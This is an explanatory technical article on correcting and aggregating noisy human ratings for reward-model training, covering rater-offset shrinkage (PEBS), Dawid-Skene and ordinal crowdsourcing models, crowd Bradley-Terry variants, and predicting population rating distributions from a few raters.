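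Suppose four raters judge every item without error. If all four say yes to anything in the top half, the ratings divide the items into only two groups, and the accuracy is 0.5. If they instead say yes to the top 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% respectively, the number of yes answers divides the items into five groups, and the accuracy rises to 0.8. The paper proves that these evenly spaced thresholds are the best possible for this measure. A single question that everyone answers can reach at most 0.73, even with the best wording.

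Shan and colleagues get an even better result by choosing each question based on the previous answers, so that each answer halves the remaining possibilities. Four questions then separate 16 groups, for an accuracy of 0.94. But this requires looking at the whole sequence of answers, because raters may have answered different questions about two items with the same number of yes answers.

The designer is in effect building a five-point scale out of four yes-or-no questions. This is attractive if people find such questions easier. But the best designs rely on raters applying sharp thresholds exactly where the designer wants them, and nobody can write a question that makes a crowdworker say yes to precisely the top 40% of chatbot responses.

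### Shrinkage with numbers

A developer who does estimate each rater's offset has to decide how far to trust the estimate. Shrinkage gives a formula for this:

weight = t² / (t² + V)

corrected offset = weight × the rater's own estimate + (1 − weight) × the average of all raters

Here t² is the variance of true offsets across raters, and V is the variance of the error in the estimate of this rater's offset. The formula gives the weight that minimizes the sum of two sources of error. Noise in the estimate contributes weight² × V, and the rater's real difference from the average contributes (1 − weight)² × t².

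*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimates these quantities for PRISM's 100-point ratings. The offsets have a variance of 115.7, so a typical rater is about 11 points away from the average. Single ratings have a standard deviation of about 23.5 points, so V is 23.5² divided by the number of ratings.

Now take a rater whose scores have been 20 points higher than expected:

| Ratings so far | Weight | Offset after shrinkage | Typical error without shrinkage | Typical error with shrinkage |
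|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 23.5 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 18.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Making no correction would leave a typical error of 10.8 points. With one rating, subtracting the full 20 points is much worse than making no correction, and with about five ratings the two are equally accurate. This may be part of why normalisation went wrong at ICML. With 60 ratings, shrinkage makes hardly any difference.

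### The PEBS correction

PEBS applies shrinkage to each rater's offset and slope. PRISM participants almost never scored the same response, so Raj uses the reward model's scores as a common yardstick instead of shared items:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts the rater's scores from the reward model's: score = slope × reward + offset.
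3. Estimate how much true slopes vary, by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Average the slopes across raters, counting precise estimates more heavily.
5. Shrink each rater's slope towards this average using the formula above.
6. Treat the offsets in the same way.

Without changing the reward model, the correction produces a slope and an offset for each rater, which convert the model's score into a prediction of the rating that person would give.

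The main test used 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each, and a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. Raj fitted the lines on four fifths of each person's ratings and predicted the rest, rotating until every rating had been predicted once. The error below is the root mean squared error, in points out of 100:

| Correction | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
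| One line shared by all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduces the error by 8.6% compared with the shared line. Most of that reduction comes from fitting a separate line for each person, and shrinkage adds only 0.4 points. Shrunk lines beat the shared line once there are about five ratings per person, and unshrunk lines do so at about 20. With around three ratings per person, even the shrunk lines do worse than the shared one.

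The gain falls to 5.9% when whole conversations are held out for testing, so some of what looks like a rater's habit must come from features of the conversation, such as its topic. On the same test, a competing method that groups raters by learned types of taste achieves 8.1%.

On PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.7%. Raj also tried three reward models on both datasets, and all six combinations showed a gain.

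### Why pair accuracy stays the same

If a rater's slope is positive, PEBS can't change which of two responses that rater is predicted to prefer, or which of ten has the highest reward. For a given rater, it multiplies every reward by the same positive number and adds the same offset, so the order of the responses stays the same.

Only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope after shrinkage. Pair accuracy was 68.34% with both the shared line and PEBS. Raj proves the general result and points out that unchanged pair accuracy is therefore not evidence against the method. It is also not evidence that the method makes a reward model better at choosing.

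The correction can matter when the size of a score counts, as in the Bradley-Terry loss. PEBS lowered that loss by 5.7% on average on held-out pairs. It made almost no difference for the typical pair, so a minority of pairs accounts for the improvement. Raj attributes the improvement to people with unusual offsets, but unusual slopes seem a likelier cause, because an offset cancels out when we subtract one of a person's scores from another.

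Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward. In one test on PRISM, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. The result is promising but comes from a single combination of language model and reward model.

Raj reports a bigger effect from relabelling preference pairs with corrected rewards and then training new language models on them. Pair accuracy on new users rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. This is consistent with the proof, because the new models learn from different data. But if both responses in a pair get the same rater's correction, corrected and uncorrected rewards rank them in the same order. The new labels would then be the reward model's own rankings, and the gain would come from replacing noisy human choices with them. Relabelling with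 uncorrected rewards would test this.

A developer could also put the raw grades on a common scale before training the reward model, by subtracting each rater's offset and dividing by the rater's slope. This could change pair accuracy, particularly for models that learn to predict grades, because Ben's 2 and Ana's 4 would become the same target. PEBS doesn't change the reward model, so its results don't show whether this would help.

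### What the PEBS correction measures

Much of the gain comes from knowing each person's usual score and doesn't depend on the reward model. Correcting only the offsets reduces the PRISM error by 7.5%, and Raj found that this reduction appears even after shuffling the rewards so that they carry no information about the responses. For example, knowing that a person usually gives scores around 80 is enough to predict their next score better. Correcting the slopes as well adds only about one percentage point, and this additional gain does depend on a meaningful reward.

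The slopes may not describe how people use the scale either. A rater's line is flat if the rater squeezes all scores together, but also if the rater spreads them widely and ranks the responses differently from the reward model. Eva prefers short answers, so if the reward model scores long ones higher, her line could even slope downwards. Shrinkage would then pull it towards an upward slope, as if her preference were an error. Raj reports that most of the variation in PRISM slopes comes from differences in what people value, not from rating noise. PEBS therefore adjusts for differences of opinion as well as miscalibration.

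Shrinkage can also make predictions worse, especially for unusual raters. Compared with the shared line, PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of the PRISM participants. Shrinkage adds the most error to the estimates for raters who have few ratings and a truly extreme way of scoring, and Raj recommends checking such raters separately where their views matter. Corrections by demographic group can't replace individual ones. Of six traits, only gender had a detectable link with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

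Some of the tests on other models failed badly. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five graded qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the correction changed the error on coherence as follows:

| Base model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20%, not distinguishable from zero |
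| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% |

A negative figure means the error grew, and for the last two models it more than doubled. Those two also gave nearly the same coherence score to every response. This could explain the failure, because a line fitted to scores that barely vary has a very unreliable slope. Raj treats the pattern as an observation, not a proven cause. After training on verbosity instead, all four models improved by about 42% on coherence but got worse on verbosity. Since none of these "raters" is a person, the failures are better evidence about unstable reward scores than about human habits.

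The result on MultiPref, whose raters used a five-point comparison scale, is a more relevant warning for most developers. A formula had predicted the gain on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points, but for MultiPref it predicted 18% and the actual gain was 0.5%. PEBS assumes continuous scores with normally distributed errors, which is a reasonable approximation for a 100-point slider. On a scale with only a few categories, a harsh rater can't go below the lowest one, and adding a constant to "slightly better" has no clear meaning.

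## Inferring a correct label from several noisy ordinal ratings

After correcting for each rater's habits, a developer still has several grades per response. Sometimes a response has one correct grade, for example when the guidelines define each point on the scale by the number of factual errors. The developer can then try to infer that grade from all the ratings together. Methods for doing this assume that a correct grade exists.

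### Mean, median and majority vote

Suppose the correct grade is 4 and five people rate the response.

| Grades | What went wrong | Mean | Median | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 3, 1 | One careless rater | 3.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | Small errors both ways | 4 | 4 | 3 and 5 tie |
| 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | Most raters are too harsh | 3.4 | 3 | 3 |

The mean works well when errors are small and fall evenly on both sides, but one extreme rating can shift it a lot. The median barely moves, because it ignores how far off that rating is. Majority vote also resists extreme ratings, as long as they aren't all the same grade, but it treats a rating that is one grade off the same as one that is far off. None of the three corrects an error that most raters share.

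All three also count every rater equally, even one who clicks at random.

### Dawid and Skene's error tables

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed giving each rater a table of error rates. For each correct grade, the table lists how often the rater gives each possible answer. Nobody knows the correct grades or the error rates at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Label each item by majority vote.
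2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing the rater's answers with the current labels.
3. For each item and each possible grade, multiply how common the grade is by each rater's probability of answering as they did. Scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels settle.

Suppose Ana, harsh Ben and a new rater, Finn, grade 60 responses from 1 to 3. Finn answers at random. At least two raters agree on every response, and majority vote gives each grade to 20 of them. Step 2 produces these counts:

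| Majority label | Ana's 1s, 2s and 3s | Ben's 1s, 2s and 3s | Finn's 1s, 2s and 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 1, 1 | 18, 1, 1 | 10, 5, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 18, 1 | 3, 16, 1 | 5, 10, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 18 | 1, 4, 15 | 5, 5, 10 |

Finn matches the label half the time, although random answers should be right only a third of the time. His match rate is too high because his own answers helped decide the vote that set the label.

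Now take a response that Ana graded 3 and the other two graded 2. The three grades are equally common, so step 3 needs only the error rates:

- If the correct grade is 1: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0006
- If it is 2: 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.020
- If it is 3: 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.045

Scaled to add up to 1, these give grade 3 a probability of 69%, so the algorithm overturns the vote. The table shows this response along with two others:

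| Ana, Ben, Finn | Majority label | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | 3 | Under 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2% | 37% | 61% |

Ben and Finn outvote Ana on both of the last two responses, but the inferred label matches their grade only when Ben's grade is higher than Ana's. Ben often gives a 2 to a response that deserves a 3 and rarely gives a 3 to one that deserves a 2, so his 3 is stronger evidence than his 2.

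In the next round, Finn's rating of 2 on the second of these responses counts as 30% correct instead of fully correct. This lowers his estimated accuracy, so his later votes get less weight.

Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that the algorithm can settle on a fit that is only locally best, so the starting labels matter. The method also assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the correct grade, and that a rater's error rates are the same for every item with that grade.

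### Why ordered grades need more

Dawid and Skene's tables treat grades as unordered categories, so mistaking a 4 for a 5 is the same kind of error as mistaking a 1 for a 5.

The algorithm has to learn every error rate separately, which is wasteful. A rater who often gives a 5 to responses that deserve a 4 probably also gives some 4s to responses that deserve a 3, but the algorithm can't use that pattern. The table has 6 free error rates on a three-point scale, 20 on a five-point scale and 9,900 on PRISM's 100-point scale. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the number of ratings must grow at least in proportion to the number of raters times the square of the number of grades.

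Ignoring the order of the grades can also lead to a poor final choice. Suppose the algorithm gives a response a 40% chance of deserving a 5, a 30% chance of a 2 and a 30% chance of a 1. The most likely grade is 5, but choosing it gives an expected squared error of 7.5, compared with 3.1 for the average, 2.9. A developer can use the average after running the ordinary algorithm, but doing so doesn't reduce the number of error rates to learn.

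Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, call the tendency to mix up neighbouring grades "adjacency confusability". In their example, a radiologist might rate a possible malignancy as a malignancy, but is much less likely to give that rating to a scan with no cancer.

### Expertise and difficulty

The model in Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, starts from a continuous true quality. A rater perceives that quality with some random error and reports the nearest grade, so the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Two things determine the size of the error:

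error variance = 1 / (rater's expertise × item's easiness)

Suppose a response has a true quality of 3 and a skilled rater's typical error is half a point. The rater gives it a 3 about 68% of the time, a 4 about 16% of the time and a 5 about 0.1% of the time. One number for the rater's expertise replaces 20 error rates, and large mistakes are automatically rarer than small ones.

The estimated quality is roughly a weighted average of what the raters perceived. A rater whose typical error is half a point gets four times the weight of one whose typical error is one point.

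The model also gives each rater a probability of spamming, which means choosing a grade at random without looking at the item. High variance alone would describe spamming badly, because a spammer is as likely to give a 1 as a 3, whatever grade the item deserves.

### The entropy method

Zhou and colleagues base their model on entropy, a measure of randomness. For any proposed set of correct labels, they find the most random pattern of ratings that matches certain totals for each rater and each item, which avoids assuming structure that the data don't show. They then choose the set of labels for which this pattern is least random.

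The result is a formula with one table for the rater and one for the item:

P(rater gives grade k when c is correct) is proportional to exp(rater's entry for c and k + item's entry for c and k)

The item's table can record that everyone tends to mistake this response for a 5. Without that table, the formula reduces to Dawid and Skene's model.

The ordinal version builds these tables from simpler parts. For each cut between neighbouring grades, it records only whether the correct grade and the rater's grade are each above or below the cut. A rating of 5 is on the wrong side of one cut if the response deserves a 4, and of four cuts if it deserves a 1. With seven grades, each table needs 24 numbers instead of 49.

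### Thresholds for each rater

Another approach gives each rater their own thresholds. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse tests, and the usual version for ordered grades is the graded response model:

P(rater gives grade k or higher) = sigmoid(a × (quality − threshold for k))

Here *a* measures how sharply the rater distinguishes good responses from bad ones. The formula is an ordered logit whose thresholds and sharpness differ between raters. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the formula to language models that grade responses, with separate thresholds for each wording of the instructions.

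Suppose a response has a quality of 1 and all three raters have a sharpness of 2:

| Rater | Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% |
| Ben | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| Dev | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | 9% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 85% |

The most likely grades are 4, 3 and 5, although the raters perceive the response equally well. Dev's 5 indicates that the quality is probably above zero, but gives little information about how far above.

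Five numbers describe each rater on a five-point scale, far fewer than 20 error rates but more than a single measure of expertise. The thresholds make it unclear what the "correct grade" is. Adding 1 to every quality and every threshold leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to choose a zero point. Lakshminarayanan and Teh kept their thresholds fixed because learned thresholds could put the qualities on a different scale from the grades. A developer who learns the thresholds can still rank the responses, but has to decide which rater's thresholds to use when converting a quality back into a grade.

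### Tests against expert labels

Lakshminarayanan and Teh tested their model on ratings of how relevant web pages were to search queries, comparing the grades it inferred with experts' grades. One dataset, from the search company Yandex, has 40,340 ratings by 51 Mechanical Turk workers on a five-point scale. The other, from the search evaluation project TREC, has 91,783 ratings by 762 workers on a three-point scale. One baseline, GLAD, gives each rater an ability score and each item a difficulty score but ignores the order of the grades.

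| Method | Yandex, mean squared error | TREC, mean squared error | TREC, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.318 |
| Median | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.336 |
| Mean | 0.699 | 0.649 | 0.359 |
| GLAD | 0.760 | 0.736 | −0.045 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.423 |
| Lakshminarayanan-Teh, without difficulty | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.318 |
| Lakshminarayanan-Teh, with difficulty | 0.654 | 0.606 | 0.413 |

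The full model's squared error is about 7% below that of the plain mean on both datasets, a modest gain for such a complex model. On TREC, Dawid and Skene's method has a higher squared error than the mean but the highest correlation with the experts, and correlation may matter more to a developer who mainly needs the right order. On Yandex, the mean, Dawid-Skene and the new model have nearly the same correlation, 0.66 to 0.67.

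Methods that estimate rater expertise had a clearer advantage when there were bad raters. Lakshminarayanan and Teh added as many as nine random ratings to each Yandex item, which had about four real ones. The mean, median and majority vote got much worse, while the methods that estimate expertise degraded less. However, the fake raters chose grades uniformly at random, which is exactly how spammers behave in the model.

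Zhou and colleagues used three ordinal datasets. In the first, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household products, using seven price ranges. In the second, 165 Mechanical Turk workers guessed people's ages from 1,002 photographs, and the researchers sorted the guesses into seven age ranges. In the third, 177 workers rated 2,665 search results on a five-point scale. Latent trait analysis, one of the baselines, is another threshold model from test theory. The table gives mean squared errors:

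| Method | Prices | Ages | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.605 | 0.730 | 0.930 |
| Dawid-Skene | 1.517 | 0.852 | 0.539 |
| Latent trait analysis | 1.504 | 0.696 | 0.481 |
| Entropy method, unordered | 1.643 | 0.605 | 0.419 |
| Entropy method, ordinal | 1.466 | 0.794 | 0.384 |

The ordinal entropy method was best on prices and search results but did worse than majority vote on ages. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why. Using the order of the labels can't be a mistake in itself, since latent trait analysis also uses it and beat majority vote on ages. The number of parameters can't be the reason either, because the unordered version of the entropy method has more and did best there. A developer couldn't have predicted this failure from the type of data, so it is worth checking any of these methods on some items with known grades.

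The comparison also leaves out the plain mean. The Yandex and TREC results show that majority vote is a weak baseline for squared error, so averaging might have achieved part of the improvement on search results.

The method's confidence in a label was a useful guide to whether the label was correct. On the search results, labels with a probability above 0.9 were wrong 0.1% of the time, and those below 0.5 were wrong 42% of the time. A developer could therefore pay for extra ratings only on the uncertain items.

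More recent work hasn't found a clearly best method. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) compared item response models with other methods on six datasets of unordered labels. The item response models were more stable than most of the alternatives but not always the best. They also trained classifiers on the crowd's labels. Some methods improved classification over majority vote, but none significantly improved both classification and calibration (how well a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right). A reward model's score differences also represent probabilities, so better labels may not be enough to make the sizes of those differences trustworthy.

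### Crowd versions of Bradley-Terry

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and several methods estimate each rater's reliability along with the rewards. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to do this. Each has a formula in which d is the reward of response A minus that of response B.

Crowd-BT, from 2013, assumes that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability w and the reverse of it otherwise:

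P(rater prefers A) = w × sigmoid(d) + (1 − w) × sigmoid(−d)

The Boltzmann-rational model, which Shejole and colleagues use, multiplies the reward difference by the rater's competence b:

P(rater prefers A) = sigmoid(b × d)

A random clicker has a w of 0.5 or a b of 0. The two models differ most on easy pairs:

| Reward difference | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, w = 0.8 | Boltzmann-rational, b = 0.4 |
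|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 92% |

Crowd-BT suits a rater who sometimes isn't paying attention and gets even obvious pairs wrong, whereas the Boltzmann-rational model suits one who pays attention but can't see small differences.

Shejole and colleagues alternate between estimating rewards and estimating raters' competence, much as Dawid and Skene do with labels and error rates. Unlike Crowd-BT, their method can start without any comparisons whose answers are known. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, it beat the baselines and worked well even with many spammers.

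We can't tell from comparisons alone whether most raters are competent, because reversing the sign of every reward and every b leaves the predictions unchanged. We need an outside assumption to choose the correct signs, such as that most raters are trying to answer correctly.

A third model, FactorBT, accounts for raters who are swayed by irrelevant features such as a response's position on the screen. It could help explain Response 2's lead in *HelpSteer2-Preference* if the same language models appeared in both positions.

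Raters who click at random may harm a reward model less than one might expect. If 30% of answers are random, a 90% preference looks like 78%, and the learned score difference falls from 2.20 to 1.27. When the random answers are spread evenly over the data, all the differences shrink but keep their order. Estimating rater reliability should help more when some prompts happened to get most of the bad raters, or when the data are scarce.

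*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) combines raters' votes before training a reward model. It replaces majority vote with a spectral method that infers each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement between raters. Earlier work proved that this method withstands a small cartel of raters who try to steer the result.

All of these methods use only the direction of a preference. A developer could also use its strength by putting rater-specific thresholds into the ordered logit loss, but would then have to estimate several more parameters for each rater.

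### Few ratings and shared mistakes

These methods require a record of who gave each rating, and *HelpSteer2* doesn't identify its raters. They also require enough ratings from each person. In the search data that Zhou and colleagues used, the average worker rated about 90 items, which is fewer than five ratings for each of that worker's 20 error rates. More than ten workers rated only one item.

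A simpler option is the one-coin model, which describes each rater by a single probability of being right and treats all wrong answers as equally likely. It needs much less data, but it can't represent Ben's harshness and again ignores the order of the grades. Many preference datasets have only one rater per pair. A crowd version of Bradley-Terry can still use such data if a reward model scores the responses, because what the reward model learns from one rater's pairs improves its scores for another rater's pairs.

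Shared mistakes are harder to correct than independent ones. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time on a two-way question, and both choose A. If their mistakes are independent, A is right with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 80%, because the second answer adds no information. Dawid and Skene's method assumes independence, so it is overconfident when raters share mistakes. Worse, it estimates that both raters are more reliable because they agree.

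The price data show that having many raters can help very little. All 155 students guessed the price of every product, yet majority vote chose the wrong range for 67.5% of the products. The students as a group underestimated prices. Dawid and Skene's method still got 65% wrong, because it estimates each rater's accuracy from their agreement with the others, which doesn't reveal an error that they all make.

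*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reports a case in which estimating rater reliability reduced accuracy. The raters were AI agents answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Majority vote was right 62.4% of the time and Dawid-Skene only 50%. A method that corrects for dependence between agents reached about 71% without known answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, no method of combining answers beat majority vote. Human raters may share fewer mistakes than AI agents do, but they will share some if they follow the same guidelines or all find a confident tone persuasive.

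### When a minority view counts as an error

All these methods can go wrong on questions of taste. In the earlier example, 70% of people would sincerely give a response a 4 and 30% would give it a 2. A model that assumes there is one correct grade and that each rater has a 70% chance of being right will assign the 4 a probability of 97% after ten ratings that split 7 to 3. Doubling the data to twenty ratings that split 14 to 6 raises that probability to 99.9%, although the population is as divided as before.

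A minority rater's choices can even count against the responses she prefers. Suppose Eva chooses the shorter response in most pairs where other raters choose the longer one. The Boltzmann-rational model may then assign her a negative competence, which represents an adversary. From then on, each time she picks the shorter response, her choice counts as evidence for the longer one.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *GPM*, object to treating every departure from a single true value as an error. Their model assumes that each item's true label is a probability distribution over the grades. A rating is either drawn from that distribution or spam, so a serious rater can disagree with the majority without losing credibility.

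They tested it on 2,833 film ratings by 69 users, and took a film's average rating from a much larger crowd as the truth. The table gives the typical error in points on a five-point scale:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | 1.229 |
| GLAD | 0.636 |
| Lakshminarayanan-Teh | 0.429 |
| *GPM* | 0.223 |

The comparison favours *GPM* because the "truth" is an average opinion rather than a correct grade. It also leaves out the plain mean, which might have done about as well. *GPM* classed only 1% of the users as spammers, so its estimates should be close to simple averages. Each film had about 16 ratings, and if individual ratings vary by about one point, their average has a typical error of 0.25 points.

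By contrast, in a simulation where each item did have one true score, the Lakshminarayanan-Teh model had an error of 0.305, compared with 0.466 for *GPM* and 0.602 for the mean. Each model did better when its own assumption about the truth was correct. The developer often can't tell from the ratings alone which assumption is correct, and so has to choose one.

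## Predicting a population's ratings from a few raters

A developer who treats disagreement as real opinion can target the distribution of ratings across the population instead of a single correct label. Asking everyone about every response is impractical, so the developer has to estimate from a few people's answers how the rest would have answered. Developers who never choose a target still have one, because training a single reward model on all the raters' comparisons combines their opinions by a definite rule.

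### What pooled training estimates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda counts, a well-known voting method. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each response in the set, counting the comparison with itself as one half. A model trained to predict individual scores with squared error instead learns each response's mean score.

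The two rules can disagree even when the majority is on the side of the mean. The proof uses three responses and a population that splits into three groups:

| Group | Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Mean value** | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

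Response A has by far the highest mean, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. But B has the highest Borda count, because it beats C by 90% to 10%, while A beats C by only 60% to 40%. If the training data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The model then predicts that 46% of people prefer A to B, but 60% actually do.

Without C in the data, A would score 0.41 higher than B. The order of the top two responses therefore depends on whether the developer also collected comparisons with a third response that few people like.

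This problem comes from responses like A, which divide people much more than the others do, rather than from ordinary rater noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rules give the same order if people's deviations from the mean follow the same distribution for every response, under mild conditions on its shape.

In general, comparisons alone can't determine the mean. Suppose everyone values response A at 0, half the population values B at 3, and the other half values B at −1. B has the higher mean. If B's values were instead 1 and −3, A would have the higher mean. Both populations split 50–50 when asked to choose, so no method that uses only their choices can distinguish them.

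Graded ratings could distinguish them, which is a good argument for collecting preference strength. But a mean doesn't adjust for how each person uses the scale, so Dev, who uses only the ends, would have more influence than Ana. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters can sometimes gain by misreporting under the Borda count, and under a mean they can gain just by exaggerating.

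The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a model that can give each response any score. Many preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt. For a single pair, the Borda count favours the majority's choice, so the effect in the example could arise only through what the model learns from other prompts.

### Guessing 19 people's answers from 20 others

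Neither the Borda count nor the mean describes the whole distribution of opinion. Kagrecha and colleagues tested how well a few people's answers predict that distribution, and whether the number of points on the scale matters.

A language model wrote the 1,020 attitude questions, based on topics from the Pew Research Center. Forty people in Thailand, mostly students and freelancers, answered all of them on the 11-point scale. The researchers dropped one person who gave more neutral answers than the instructions allowed, then randomly assigned 20 people to an input group and 19 to an output group, which stood in for the population.

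For each question, a method sees the answers of some people in the input group and predicts the share of the output group that chose each point. The researchers score the prediction with a loss on cumulative probabilities:

loss = average over cuts of −[P × log Q + (1 − P) × log(1 − Q)]

A cut is a gap between two neighbouring points on the scale, so an 11-point scale has ten cuts. P is the share of the output group that answered below the cut, and Q is the predicted share.

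The cumulative loss takes the order of the scale points into account. Suppose everyone in the output group chooses the top of a three-point scale. One method gives the middle point a probability of 99% and the other two 0.5% each, while another gives the bottom point 99% and the other two 0.5% each. The usual log loss is 5.30 for both, because both gave the top point a probability of 0.5%. The cumulative loss is 2.65 for the first method and 4.95 for the second, because the second put most of its probability further from the top point.

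The baseline method averages the input group's answers and pulls the result towards a prior:

predicted share below a cut = g × prior share + (1 − g) × share of the input answers below the cut

The prior is the output group's average distribution over all questions. The researchers tuned the weight g separately for each number of input people. The method is a form of shrinkage, applied to a question's distribution instead of a rater's habits.

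The alternative is a small neural network that predicts the full distribution of the output group's answers. Its input is the input people's answers, with each person always in the same position, and doesn't include the text of the question. The researchers train it on four fifths of the questions, using the output group's real answers as targets, and test it on the rest. In training, the network can learn how each person's answers relate to everyone else's, for example that a 2 from one person usually goes with a 4 from most others.

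The researchers measured how many fewer people the network needed to match the baseline:

| Points on the scale | Saving when predicting the full distribution | Saving when predicting which side people take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 5 | 44% | 29% |
| 11 | 54% | 36% |

With five points, the network needed about 10 people to match the average of 18. With two points, it needed about 17.

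The last column uses two losses that are closer to reward learning. One scores the predicted share of positive answers among the non-neutral answers, and the other counts each neutral answer as half positive. The savings were about the same for both. A two-point scale has no neutral answers, so there both losses are identical to the cumulative loss.

### Why averaging wastes detail

To predict the share of people whose ratings fall below a cut, averaging uses only whether each rating is below that cut. If the cut is between 3 and 4, a 1 and a 3 count the same.

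Suppose a third of responses are good, a third are middling and a third are poor. 90% of the population would give a good response a 4 or a 5, compared with 50% for a middling response and 10% for a poor one. Ben, a harsh rater, gives good responses a 3, middling ones a 2 and poor ones a 1. He never gives a 4 or a 5, so averaging how often raters do makes the same prediction for every response when Ben is the only rater. The network can learn from earlier items that Ben's 3 goes with a 90% share, his 2 with 50% and his 1 with 10%. If Ben had only two buttons and always clicked thumbs down, neither method could distinguish good responses from poor ones using his ratings.

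Kagrecha and colleagues argue that the same should hold for other kinds of questions. Reducing an answer to above or below a cutoff discards more information when the scale has more points, so a method that uses the full answer should have a bigger advantage. The argument assumes that some of the discarded information helps predict other people's answers and that the network has enough data to use it well.

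The last column of the table is more useful for a developer who trains on comparisons. Its target is only the share of people on each side, but knowing how strongly each rater answered still helped to predict it. For example, when a rater who nearly always gives −1 or 1 gives a 5, that is evidence of how other people are likely to answer.

The 54% and 44% savings come from comparing two aggregation methods on the same scale, so they don't mean that 11-point answers are better than five-point answers. They do mean that a comparison of scales can depend on the aggregation method. A developer who tests a finer scale with simple averaging might conclude that the extra points are useless, even though a better method could have used them.

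### What the savings cost

The network needs training data from an output group, which costs money. Kagrecha and colleagues work through a project with 10,000 questions on a five-point scale, where the developer would normally average 20 ratings per question:

| | Averaging | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Regular ratings | 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 | 14 × 10,000 = 140,000 |
| Extra ratings for training | 0 | 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 |
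| Total | 200,000 | 160,000 |

The 29% saving reduces the ratings needed per question from 20 to about 14. For 10,000 questions, the total falls by only 20%, from 200,000 to 160,000, because it includes 20,000 ratings to train the network. The network breaks even with averaging at about 3,300 questions. For 2,000 questions, it would need 48,000 ratings, while averaging would need 40,000.

Most preference datasets have far fewer than 20 ratings per item. If the same percentage held for three raters, the network would save less than one rating per item and break even at about 23,000 items. It couldn't reduce the cost of a dataset that has only one rating per item, although it might make better use of that rating.

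The example also assumes that the same 14 people rate all 10,000 items. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 raters, each of whom saw only part of the data. Kagrecha and colleagues suggest marking the missing answers in the network's input or, when most answers are missing, adding information about the raters and items. They haven't tested either suggestion.

### What the experiment leaves open

Because the five-point and two-point answers are merged 11-point ones, the results can't show whether a finer scale makes people's answers noisier.

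The merging was partly random, which made the coarser answers a little noisier than they had to be. To make each of the five points cover an equal part of the original scale, the researchers turned an answer of 1 into a 0 with probability 0.6 and into a 1 with probability 0.4. For the two-point scale, they assigned neutral answers to a side at random.

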